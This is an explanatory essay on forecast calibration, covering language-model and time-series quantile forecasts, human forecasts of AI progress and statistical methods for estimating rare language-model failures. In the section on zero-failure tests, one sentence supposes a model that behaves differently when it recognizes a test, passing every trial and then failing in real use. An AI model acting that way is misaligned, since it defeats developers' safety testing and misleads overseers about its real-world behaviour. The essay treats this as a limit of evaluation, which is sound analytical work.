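Greater size and post-training each made the epidemic forecasts worse, and together they made them far worse than either did alone. Post-training increased the error at least tenfold in 41% of epidemics for the smaller model and 63% for the larger one. At 16 days ahead, the four versions had similar errors.

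Some forecasts were absurdly high. No simulated population was larger than 1 million, yet the large post-trained model had an average CRPS of about 4 × 10¹⁶, even after the researchers discarded the most extreme cases. The models received only numbers, with no indication of the population size, and evidently continued the exponential growth for months.

The models in this comparison continued each sequence of numbers ten times instead of stating quantiles, so the comparison does not show whether the upper quantiles or the medians were worse. Merrill and colleagues write that the damage spread from the tail to the typical case. By "tail" they mean the epidemics with the worst forecasts, not the upper end of a forecast, and by "typical case" they mean ordinary epidemics.

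### Telling the models what they are forecasting

In the epidemic, housing and inflation tests, the models had received only unlabelled numbers. A person who knows that a series describes an epidemic would expect it to peak, so Merrill and colleagues tried giving the models more information. A general warning that the trend "may or may not continue" weakened the correlation for house prices but left it strongly negative for COVID-19 and hyperinflation.

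Naming the subject affected the correlation very differently across topics. For COVID-19, giving the country and start date changed the correlation from −0.49 to +0.39. For house prices, naming the subject raised the correlation by 0.86, from negative to positive. For measles, saying only that the numbers described a communicable disease weakened the correlation from −0.50 to −0.08 at 20 weeks and from −0.45 to −0.27 at 16 weeks. For hyperinflation, naming the country and period made no difference.

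The COVID-19 and housing improvements may reflect memorization rather than better forecasting. Companies trained most of these models after those outcomes occurred, so a model given the country and date may have memorized what happened. More capable models have probably memorized more. The measles sentence avoids this problem because it does not name the disease, the state or the year.

Being able to recall the history did not help the models forecast hyperinflation. When the researchers asked four models what had happened to the economy in each of the 12 episodes, 46 of the 48 answers identified the crisis. Claude Opus 4.6's response for one Brazil forecast included the possibility that a currency reform could end the hyperinflation, but the forecast still followed the trend. Its medians were about seven million times the eventual price level, so in this case the centre of the forecast was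 wrong as well as the tail.

### Were the 90th percentiles too high?

Merrill and colleagues attribute the results to more capable models detecting exponential growth and raising their 90th percentiles to follow it. When growth stops, the outcome falls far below the 90th percentile and the pinball loss is large. They describe this as miscalibration of the upper tail.

A 90th percentile should be above the outcome nine times in ten. A large gap between the percentile and the outcome adds to the pinball loss even when the percentile is right, so a higher loss can come from lower accuracy without any change in calibration. The exceedance rate, which is how often outcomes exceed the stated percentile, tests calibration directly. An appendix to the paper gives this rate as an average across models. The game figures are for the four quantities that often fall, at the longest horizon.

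| Stated quantile | Correct exceedance rate | Game | Measles, 16 weeks ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 50% | 56% | 90% |
| 90th percentile | 10% | 39% | 79% |

Outcomes exceeded the models' 90th percentiles far more than 10% of the time, so these percentiles were usually too low. The share of outcomes below the 90th percentile was closer to the correct 90% for more capable models, and its correlation with capability was +0.53 in the game and +0.54 for measles. By this measure, more capable models had better calibrated upper tails than weaker ones, contrary to what the paper's main text suggests. The paper also says outcomes rarely reach the upper tail, but 79% of the measles outcomes were above the 90th percentile.

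The tails were still worse calibrated than the centres. In the game, the exceedance rate was off by 6 percentage points at the median and 29 at the 90th percentile. For measles, it was off by 40 points at the median and 69 at the 90th percentile. The tails were also worse when measured by the ratio of actual to stated rates.

For measles, much of the error came from medians that were too low, since nine outcomes in ten exceeded them. If the errors were normally distributed, the spread was too narrow in both tests, with the 90th percentile only about a third as far above the median as it should have been. Raising the measles medians to the correct level would have helped, but too many outcomes would still have exceeded the 90th percentiles.

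A model can have a better exceedance rate than another model but a much worse pinball loss. Suppose ten regions each have 1,000 cases. One model's 90th percentile is 800 for every region. Every outcome exceeds it, and the average loss is 0.9 × 200 = 180. A second model's 90th percentile is 800 for seven regions and 50,000 for the other three. 70% of outcomes exceed it, which is closer to the correct 10%, but the average loss is about 1,600.

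The more capable models seem to have made this second kind of error. Their 90th percentiles were too low in most cases and far too high in some. Raising all of them would improve the exceedance rate but also increase the largest losses. Forecasting better would require distinguishing the series that will keep growing from the rest.

The choice of scale also affects the result. If the true number of cases is 1,000, a median forecast of 10,000 has a pinball loss of 4,500 and a median forecast of 100 has a loss of 450, although both are wrong by a factor of ten. Scoring the logarithms would treat these errors equally and reduce the influence of forecasts that are far too high. Exceedance rates would stay the same, because taking logarithms does not change which number is larger.

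### Scores at a single threshold

In many tests, language models give only the probability of an event, such as a civilization's treasury being larger at turn 180 than at turn 60. A common score for such forecasts is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the result (1 if the event happens, 0 if not). On yes-or-no questions about the same games, more capable models did better, with a correlation of +0.45.

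The reversal appears even when the same forecasts are scored both ways, so different questions do not explain it. Merrill and colleagues used the models' stated quantiles to calculate the probability that each of the four game quantities would exceed its median outcome across the games. The correlation between capability and accuracy was +0.50 by Brier score and −0.51 by CRPS. For measles at 16 weeks, they tried nine thresholds between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the actual outcomes. More capable models did better at every threshold, with correlations of +0.28 to +0.55, but the correlation by CRPS was −0.40.

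This is possible because the CRPS adds up the squared error at every threshold, including those far above anything that happened. Suppose almost no outcome is above 5,000 cases, but a model's 90th percentile is 405,000. The model then gives at least a 10% chance of exceeding each of the 400,000 thresholds in between. When the outcome is below a threshold, a 10% chance of exceeding it adds only 0.01 to the score, but over the whole span the total is at least 4,000.

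In the measles test, the best models had an average CRPS of about 400 at 16 weeks, while o4-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and a version of Grok 4.1 averaged above 100,000. A few extreme forecasts could therefore have determined a model's rank.

Which models are better therefore depends on the decision. A hospital that needs to know whether cases will exceed its 200 beds can use the probability that they will, and the more capable models estimated such probabilities better. A health department that orders vaccine doses in proportion to the 90th percentile would do better with the less capable models, whose percentiles were too low but rarely absurd. Merrill and colleagues recommend reporting a score for the whole distribution alongside threshold scores. Exceedance rates belong in such reports too, because neither kind of score shows whether an upper quantile is too high or too low.

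### Models built for numerical forecasting

Time-series foundation models learn from a large collection of numerical series, such as electricity demand and retail sales, and can then forecast a new series without further training. Developers use the pinball loss to train many of them to forecast quantiles, which language models are usually not trained to do.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Adler, Chang and colleagues, 2025) compared five foundation models with two older kinds of forecasting model on six datasets. It measured the gap between the share of outcomes that should fall below each forecast quantile and the share that did, averaged over nine quantiles from 10% to 90%. On five of the datasets, the average gap was about 1 to 8 percentage points for the foundation models and 6 to 20 for the older methods. On the sixth, monthly patent filings, it was at least 15 points for every model. The foundation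 models did not consistently make their ranges too narrow or too wide. Adler and colleagues think this is probably because the models were trained on the pinball loss.

Calibration and pinball loss also ranked the models differently on blood glucose data. ARIMA, an older method, had a slightly lower total pinball loss than any foundation model. But its ranges were much too wide, and its average calibration gap was 14 points, compared with 3 for the foundation model TiRex.

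Adler and colleagues also found that calibration errors were generally smaller at the 10th and 90th percentiles than over the whole distribution. They caution that the two figures are not directly comparable. Ranges that are too wide can cause an error of at most 10 points at either percentile.

### Errors from the 1st percentile to the 99th

*Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) goes further into the tails, testing four models at 13 quantile levels on 42 datasets. The models produce quantiles in different ways. Chronos-2 outputs them directly, Moirai outputs the parameters of a mixture of distributions, Chronos-T5 assigns probabilities to thousands of small ranges of values, and Sundial generates possible future paths. The table shows the average absolute gap, in percentage points, between the stated and observed shares of outcomes below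 each quantile.

| Quantile | Moirai | Chronos-2 | Chronos-T5 | Sundial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st percentile | 1.0 | 1.0 | 13.3 | 15.4 |
| 10th percentile | 5.1 | 5.8 | 14.3 | 20.2 |
| Median | 8.7 | 10.2 | 11.0 | 11.8 |
| 90th percentile | 4.2 | 4.6 | 10.4 | 19.3 |
| 95th percentile | 2.7 | 2.9 | 9.2 | 18.3 |
| 99th percentile | 0.9 | 1.1 | 6.6 | 12.8 |

For Moirai and Chronos-2, the absolute error is largest near the centre and smallest at the extremes, but the relative error has the opposite pattern. Chronos-2's error is 20% of the stated exceedance rate at the median, 46% at the 90th percentile and 110% at the 99th.

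Chance contributes to the gaps, but less in the tails. With 50 independent forecasts, a perfectly calibrated model would have an average absolute gap of about 5.6 percentage points at the median and 1.2 at the 99th percentile. Most of the datasets had at least 200 forecast periods, so chance should explain only part of the pattern. Even so, the small tail errors of Moirai and Chronos-2 are weak evidence that these models forecast extremes better than typical values.

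Chronos-T5 and Sundial were poorly calibrated in the tails. At the 1st percentile, their calibration errors were more than ten times the stated 1%. At the 99th, Sundial's average gap implies that outcomes exceeded its forecast roughly 12% to 14% of the time instead of 1%, since a forecast that is too high can be off by at most 1 percentage point. Both models estimate quantiles from samples, but too few samples cannot be the main reason for the errors, because increasing the number from 100 to 500 barely changed their calibration.

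Unlike Chronos-2, these two models were not trained on the pinball loss. Neither was Moirai, but its tails were about as well calibrated as those of Chronos-2, so that training is not essential to calibrate the tails that well.

A model can also be well calibrated on average but poorly calibrated for certain forecasts. On one set of traffic speeds, a small version of Chronos-T5 had an average calibration gap of only about 3 points. But when it predicted congestion, actual speeds exceeded its 90th percentile 29% of the time, nearly three times the expected 10%. When it predicted fast traffic, they did so 4% of the time.

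### Quantiles that a model never learned

A user can request a 99th percentile even if the model doesn't predict one. *t0* (Meyer, Sole and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of forecasting models. The first, t0-alpha, learned to predict only five quantiles, from the 10th percentile to the 90th. Its software returns the 90th percentile when a user requests any higher quantile. On a benchmark of 97 forecasting tasks, outcomes exceeded this supposed 99th percentile 10.7% of the time. TiRex has the same limitation.

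Meyer and colleagues tested a correction that needs no retraining. It assumes that the chance of exceeding a value falls exponentially above the 90th percentile, at a rate set by the distance between the 75th and 90th percentiles. If those percentiles are 100 and 150, the estimated 95th percentile is about 188 and the 99th about 276. With the correction, outcomes exceeded the estimated 95th percentile 5.2% of the time and the estimated 99th 1.6% of the time. The correction also cut average pinball loss at the 99th percentile by almost half.

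The correction worked well for these data, but it assumes the tail has a particular shape. If the true tail followed a power law, the estimates would fall further below the true values at higher quantile levels. A later model in the family, t0-beta, learned 21 quantile levels, up to the 99th percentile.

A model that learns extreme quantiles directly can still predict other quantiles poorly. On 12 of the tasks, outcomes exceeded Chronos-2's 99th percentile 1.6% of the time, but its 80% ranges contained only 74% of outcomes. The 80% ranges of t0-alpha contained almost exactly 80%. But on hourly electricity prices in Texas, ranges from both t0 models contained only 74% to 75% of prices and missed some of the most extreme spikes.

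Corrections fitted near the centre can also make the tails worse. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* used each dataset's early forecasts to correct its later ones. Before correction, the average gap at the 99th percentile was 5.3 points. A method that fits a separate adjustment for each level reduced the gap to 1.7 points when the early data included the 99th percentile. When the method was fitted only on the 10th to the 90th percentiles, it used the 90th percentile's adjustment for the 99th, and the gap grew to 10.6 points. Another method, which fits a smooth curve and extends it beyond the levels used to fit it, reduced the gap to 2.7 points.

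Developers can also fine-tune language models on the pinball loss, but the same limit applies. A model trained on losses between the 10th and 90th percentiles gets no direct feedback on its 99th-percentile forecasts.

*Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* estimates quantiles from a language model's internal representations, and these estimates also become less accurate away from the median. The errors are in recovering the model's own distribution, not in predicting outcomes.

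## Forecasts of AI progress and of rare AI failures

Since 2021, several groups have given probability distributions for AI progress, and the outcomes are now known. Most outcomes were above the median forecasts. Whether they were also above the upper quantiles depended heavily on who made the forecast and when.

### Benchmark scores

In August 2021, the Berkeley computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt and his research group started a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind to predict the best AI scores on four benchmarks on 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) compares the first outcomes with the forecast distributions. On MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, the forecasters expected 12.7% and the best score was 50.3%. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams, they expected 57.1% and the best score was 68%. Both scores were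 in the far upper tail of the forecast distributions. Progress was somewhat faster than forecast on a video benchmark and somewhat slower on a test of robustness, but the forecasters had given both outcomes a reasonable probability.

Hypermind's software limited how wide a distribution could be. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, thought there was a 40% chance that a looser limit would have put the MMLU score inside his 90% interval. For MATH, he was 90% sure the score would have been above his 95th percentile even with a looser limit. Samotsvety, a separate forecasting group, had no such limit and put a MATH score of 50.3% at about the 75th percentile of its forecast for 2026, four years later.

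The MATH outcome also depended on a single result, which appeared on the day the forecasts resolved. The previous best score was about 7%, so a delay of one day would have put the outcome below the forecast. A good distribution for such a score may need two peaks, one near the current score and one near the score after a breakthrough. A bell curve centred between them gives too little probability to both.

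The forecasts for 2023 were better. Steinhardt (2023) reports in *AI forecasting two years in* that the outcomes were at the 41st percentile of his own distribution for MATH and the 66th for MMLU. The crowd on Metaculus, another forecasting platform, did about as well. On Hypermind, the MATH score was within the forecast range, but the MMLU score was again far above it.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 included questions about the same benchmarks. Its 169 participants were experts in fields such as AI and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. The table shows the probabilities that both groups gave to what happened, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

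| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |

If these are the probabilities of progress at least that fast, all four outcomes were above both groups' medians. None was above the experts' 95th percentiles, and only the Olympiad result was above the superforecasters'. The superforecasters' 95th percentiles were better calibrated than their medians if error is the difference between the actual and correct exceedance rates (20 percentage points versus 50), but worse if it is the ratio (5 versus 2). Four outcomes are too few to support either conclusion.

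The superforecasters' tails for the MATH benchmark were adequate only because they revised their forecasts. In the first stage of the tournament, their 95th percentile for 2024 was 55%, but the best score had already reached 69.6% by June 2023. They had raised their forecasts after learning that the best score had jumped to 50.3%.

The participants did not underestimate technological progress in general. Superforecasters expected direct air capture to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million, but it removed 0.01 million.

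### The 2025 survey and the expert panel

A survey by AI Digest, a website about AI progress, provides a larger test of people's ranges. It had 421 respondents and was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, according to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025). Respondents forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025 and could add 80% ranges. Between 111 and 149 of them did so on each question. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports the results.

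| Quantity | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% ranges that contained the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% |
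| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | 2% | 0.625% | 73.0% |

Across all seven questions, about 77% of the ranges contained the outcome, far closer to the requested level than in most experiments on people. Adding a range was optional, and the people who added one may be better calibrated than the rest. Epoch AI raised the OSWorld outcome from 66.3% after publication, so the share for that row may be out of date.

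The ranges did well on average, but their upper bounds did poorly on revenue, the question with the biggest surprise. Revenue was nearly twice the median forecast, so almost all of the 42% of ranges that missed it were probably too low. If the ranges ran from the 10th percentile to the 90th, revenue exceeded people's 90th percentiles about four times as often as it should have. Still, most people's ranges included the actual revenue, even though the median forecast was $14 billion too low.

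Part of that error came from an outdated starting point. The survey listed combined revenue as $4.7 billion, based on an August figure for OpenAI, but combined revenue at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year. Even tripling the correct figure gives $19.2 billion, well short of the outcome, because revenue grew nearly fivefold.

The Forecasting Research Institute has also run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) since June 2025, regularly surveying experts, superforecasters and the public. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* notes that a model scored 33% soon after the survey closed. A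 reader pointed out that the model had solved 5 of 15 problems, so chance could easily have moved its score by 10 points or more. However, the 14% forecast for 2026 corresponds to only about two problems.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026. Panellists forecast the length of software tasks that AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert needs. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. While the survey was still open, a new model reached 3.1 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey began.

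These comparisons use medians, so they do not test the panel's upper quantiles. One panellist, Todd (2026), checked his own ranges in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He counts three of his five forecasts as within his intervals so far and two as much too slow. For example, he forecast a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026, but the best score was 94% by September.

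Reporting the typical panellist's range would also understate the group's uncertainty. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the institute's paper on the first surveys, attributes about half of the variation in forecasts to individuals' uncertainty and half to disagreement between them. If both parts are normally distributed, the group's combined distribution puts a 12% chance on outcomes above a typical individual's 95th percentile.

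### Many outcomes, one trend

AI benchmark scores, revenue and task lengths all rise faster when AI improves faster, so a forecaster who misjudges the overall pace will miss many of them at once. If ten outcomes each have a 5% chance of exceeding the stated 95th percentile, and the exceedances have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, the ten give about as much information on calibration as two independent outcomes. The more than a dozen AI outcomes in the records above therefore amount to a few tests of whether people foresaw the pace of progress between 2021 and 2026.

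Todd describes this happening in his own forecasts. In early 2025, he did not know whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would continue or return to the older trend, so he often chose a number halfway between what the two trends implied. Progress stayed on the faster trend. In a simplified version of his problem, a quantity is equally likely to double every year or to quadruple every year, so after two years it is either 4 or 16 times its starting value. A forecast of 8 times is wrong either way, while any quantile above the median should be 16 times. Allowing for the faster trend in his upper quantiles would have protected him on every question.

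Forecasters made the same kind of error about mathematics. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median estimate for when AI would solve a major open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. His own forecast gave a 7% chance by December 2027. In summer 2026, the best human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year (Alexander 2026, *The AI Forecasting Agenda*). In September, OpenAI announced an AI solution to one, though Todd says formal validation could take several years.

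AI forecasts have mostly underestimated progress for several years, so someone using them has reason to treat the stated upper quantiles as too low. Some misses are expected, however, because an event with a stated 5% chance should sometimes happen, and people remember the most dramatic failures. Alexander reports that some experts do not think AI forecasts have a special problem. The pace of progress could also slow, which could reverse the error.

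### Fixing the year or fixing the probability

The way of asking can change a forecast as much as new evidence does. AI Impacts, a research group, has repeatedly surveyed AI researchers about when "high-level machine intelligence" will exist, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2023, half of the respondents stated the number of years until the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half stated the chance that it would exist within 10, 20 and 40 years. The median answers are from Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*

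| Probability fixed by the question | Median answer | Date fixed by the question | Median answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 years | Within 10 years | 10% |
| 50% | 20 years | Within 20 years | 30% |
| 90% | 50 years | Within 40 years | 50% |

Respondents who were given a probability expected an even chance within 20 years, while those who were given a date expected it within 40. The early-tail estimate also doubled, from 5 years to 10, so the question format affected it proportionally as much as the median.

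Another change of wording had an even larger effect. Some respondents forecast when machines could do every occupation, instead of every task. When the question gave a 50% probability and asked for a date, their median answer was 70 years away instead of 20. Jobs consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close together.

In earlier experiments on quantities with known answers, giving people fixed values and asking for probabilities produced slightly better quantiles than giving them fixed probabilities and asking for values. Nobody yet knows which format gives better forecasts of machine intelligence. A survey that uses only one format will therefore understate the uncertainty. Using each format for half of the respondents at least reveals the problem.

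The answers also show that a mean can be a poor measure of typical opinion. A few respondents gave enormous numbers for the years until there is an even chance of machines that can do every task, so the mean was 1,310 years, while the median was 20.

Statistical processing can distort the tails further. AI Impacts fitted a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, to each respondent's three points and averaged the curves. For all 1,714 responses about machine intelligence, the averaged curve gave a 50% chance by 2047. A gamma distribution has only two parameters, so it often cannot pass through all three points. Adamczewski found that when the fit was poor, the largest error was always at the respondent's lowest or highest point. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%, which reduced the chance of a longer wait from 1 in 10 to 1 in 5,000.

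The fitting method minimized squared errors in probability, so it treated an error of 5 percentage points at 99% the same as one at 50%. A logarithmic score avoids the worst cases of this problem. The choice of curve made little difference to the average over all respondents, but anyone using an individual expert's tail estimates would need that expert's original answers.

### Very small probabilities

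Experts' forecasts are harder to combine when the probabilities are small. Adamczewski compares two pairs of forecasts, 1% with 10% and 0.1% with 10%. Their ordinary averages are nearly the same, 5.5% and 5.05%, although the lower forecast is ten times smaller in the second pair. An alternative is to convert the probabilities to odds, take the geometric mean, and convert the result back to a probability. This gives about 3.2% for the first pair and 1.0% for the second.

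The alternative is better only if the very low forecasts are meaningful. It also fails if anyone answers 0%, because one such answer makes the combined probability zero. Such answers are common. When AI Impacts asked researchers for the chance that machines could do every occupation within ten years, the median answer was 0% and the mean was 6%. A reader who saw only the median would conclude that researchers had ruled it out.

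If analysts replace zeros with a small number, their choice of number determines the result. Adamczewski found that the geometric mean of odds was close to the ordinary average of the survey answers when he treated every probability below about 10% as 10% and every one above 90% as 90%. An ordinary average therefore changes little whether a low forecast is 5% or 1 in a million.

Scoring gives forecasters little reason to distinguish carefully between small probabilities. Suppose an event has a true chance of 1 in 1,000, and a contest pays $100 minus $100 times the Brier score, the squared error of the stated probability. Someone who says 1% instead of 0.1% loses less than one cent on average. A logarithmic score penalizes the error more, but a few outcomes can't show which probability was right under any score. Tetlock and colleagues expected forecasting training to help less with such rare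 events. The Forecasting Research Institute lists better methods for low-probability forecasts among its current projects.

### What one can check about a one-off catastrophe

There is no useful record of past outcomes for judging a forecast of human extinction by 2100, and nobody could score the forecast if extinction happened. Survival would be only weak evidence about which forecaster was more accurate, because it is just 1.1 times as likely under a 1% forecast of extinction as under a 10% forecast.

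Evaluators can still check whether someone's forecasts are consistent. For example, the chance of extinction by 2050 cannot exceed the chance by 2100, and the chance of extinction from AI cannot exceed the chance from any cause. Evaluators can also ask for the same forecast in different formats, as AI Impacts did for timelines, and see whether it changes. These checks can expose a bad forecast, but forecasts that pass them can still be wrong by a factor of a thousand.

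Another approach is to compare forecasters' accuracy on nearer events. Of the 2022 tournament's 172 questions, 38 have resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute found no significant relationship between accuracy on those and beliefs about existential risk. The short-term record therefore gives no good reason to prefer the more or less worried participants. It is also a limited test of judgement about rare events. A rule that always predicted no change beat the typical individual participant, partly because many questions asked about unlikely events that did not happen.

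Researchers can make some unresolvable questions answerable by asking what a later panel will conclude. For example, LEAP asks for the chance that most of its panellists will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. Such answers are easy to misread. *Introducing LEAP* (2025) includes a discussion in which readers objected that the institute had reported panellists' predictions of other people's judgements as the probabilities of the scenarios themselves, and the institute then corrected its report. Someone who expects 55% of a panel to choose a scenario does not necessarily give that scenario a 55% chance.

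### Zero failures in a test

Developers can collect much better evidence about failures of a particular model, because they can run it many times. Suppose a model completes 1,000 independent trials without a failure. The observed failure rate is zero, but a model that fails 0.3% of the time would also pass all 1,000 trials about 5% of the time. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 0.3%:

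upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

where n is the number of trials. At a million uses, a rate of 0.3% means 3,000 failures. Someone who multiplied the observed mean by the number of uses would predict none. To bring the bound down to one failure in a million uses, the developer would need about 3 million trials without a failure.

A developer could avoid the misleading estimate of zero by starting with a prior distribution for the failure rate and updating it with the test results. The table compares two standard priors. The uniform prior treats all failure rates as equally likely, and the Jeffreys prior gives more weight to rates near 0% and 100%.

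| Estimate after 1,000 trials without a failure | Uniform prior | Jeffreys prior | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.069% | 0.023% | 3.0 |
| Mean | 0.100% | 0.050% | 2.0 |
| 95th percentile | 0.30% | 0.19% | 1.6 |
| 99th percentile | 0.46% | 0.33% | 1.4 |

The upper quantiles of the estimated failure rate depend less on the choice of prior than the mean and median do. A test without failures can rule out high failure rates, but it cannot distinguish 1 in 10,000 from 1 in 10 million, because a model with either rate would very probably pass. In this case, the developer has a statistical reason to report an upper bound instead of a central estimate, regardless of how harmful a failure would be. The bound should not be read as a best guess of how often the model fails.

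The bound also requires independent trials that resemble real use. If the developer ran 50 prompts 20 times each, and each prompt either always or never caused a failure, the test would contain only 50 independent trials, and the upper bound would be 5.8%. If the developer fixed the failures and the model then passed the same 1,000 trials, the result would be weak evidence about other prompts. A model that behaves differently when it recognizes a test could pass any number of trials and still fail in real use.

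### From a small test to large-scale use

Developers can learn about failures even from trials that end without one, if they know how close each trial came to failing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones et al., 2025) uses this to predict failures over far more queries than it tests. For each query, it estimates the probability that the model will produce a specified unwanted response. If the response is a particular piece of text, a developer can calculate that probability from the model's token probabilities, even when the response would almost never appear in a sample.

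Most queries have a negligible probability of failure, so the total risk depends on the few most likely to fail. Jones and colleagues measure how the highest probabilities in the test grow as the number of queries increases, then extrapolate to larger numbers. They justify this with extreme value theory, which hydrologists use for floods. They first transform each probability p into −log(−log p), a scale on which the upper tail should be roughly exponential. The highest transformed value then rises by about the same amount with every tenfold increase in queries.

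In an invented example, a developer tests 1,000 queries and finds that the number of zeros in the failure probability halves each time queries become ten times rarer.

| Share of queries at least this risky | Chance of failure per query | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 million | Test |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | Test |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 | Extrapolation |
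| 1 in 100,000 | About 1 in 3 | Extrapolation |

If the model answered each of the 1,000 queries once, it would have a 94% chance of producing no failures. But a million queries will produce about 57 failures if the pattern continues. This forecast is more useful than the observed mean of zero or the upper bound of 3,000.

About four fifths of those 57 failures come from queries rarer than 1 in 1,000, which the test can barely sample. If the pattern stopped there, and no query had more than a 1% chance of failure, a million queries would produce only about 22 failures. As with the 100-year flood, the estimate depends heavily on the shape of the tail, which the developer has to infer from a few extreme cases.

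The method also assumes that test queries come from the same distribution as queries in real use. Users differ from test designers, and they change their behaviour when they learn what a model can do. If one query in 1,000 came from someone deliberately seeking the failure, and each of these had a 10% chance of causing it, they would add 100 failures per million queries to the 57 in the forecast. A developer can reduce this problem by sampling test queries from recent use and repeating the forecast as use changes. The forecast also covers only the behaviour the developer has specified, so it gives no upper bound on the risk of a failure that nobody thought to measure.

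An earlier study, *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024), addressed a simpler problem. It estimated how often small language models, given inputs from a precisely defined distribution, would produce outputs too rare to find by random sampling. One approach, importance sampling, oversamples the inputs most likely to produce the output, then corrects for this. For example, one kind of input might make up a millionth of normal use but half of a 1,000-trial test. If the model fails on 100 of those 500 inputs, their estimated contribution to the overall failure rate is 20% of a millionth, or 1 in 5 million. Ordinary sampling would need about 15 million trials for a 95% chance of seeing at least one such failure.

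The other approach fits a distribution to the numbers inside the model that determine its output, and extrapolates into the tail. Wu and Hilton found that both approaches beat ordinary sampling and that importance sampling was the better of the two. But importance sampling can count only the kinds of failure that its search reaches. If the search misses the kind of input that causes most of the failures, the estimate will usually be too low, and the error may not show up in the test results.
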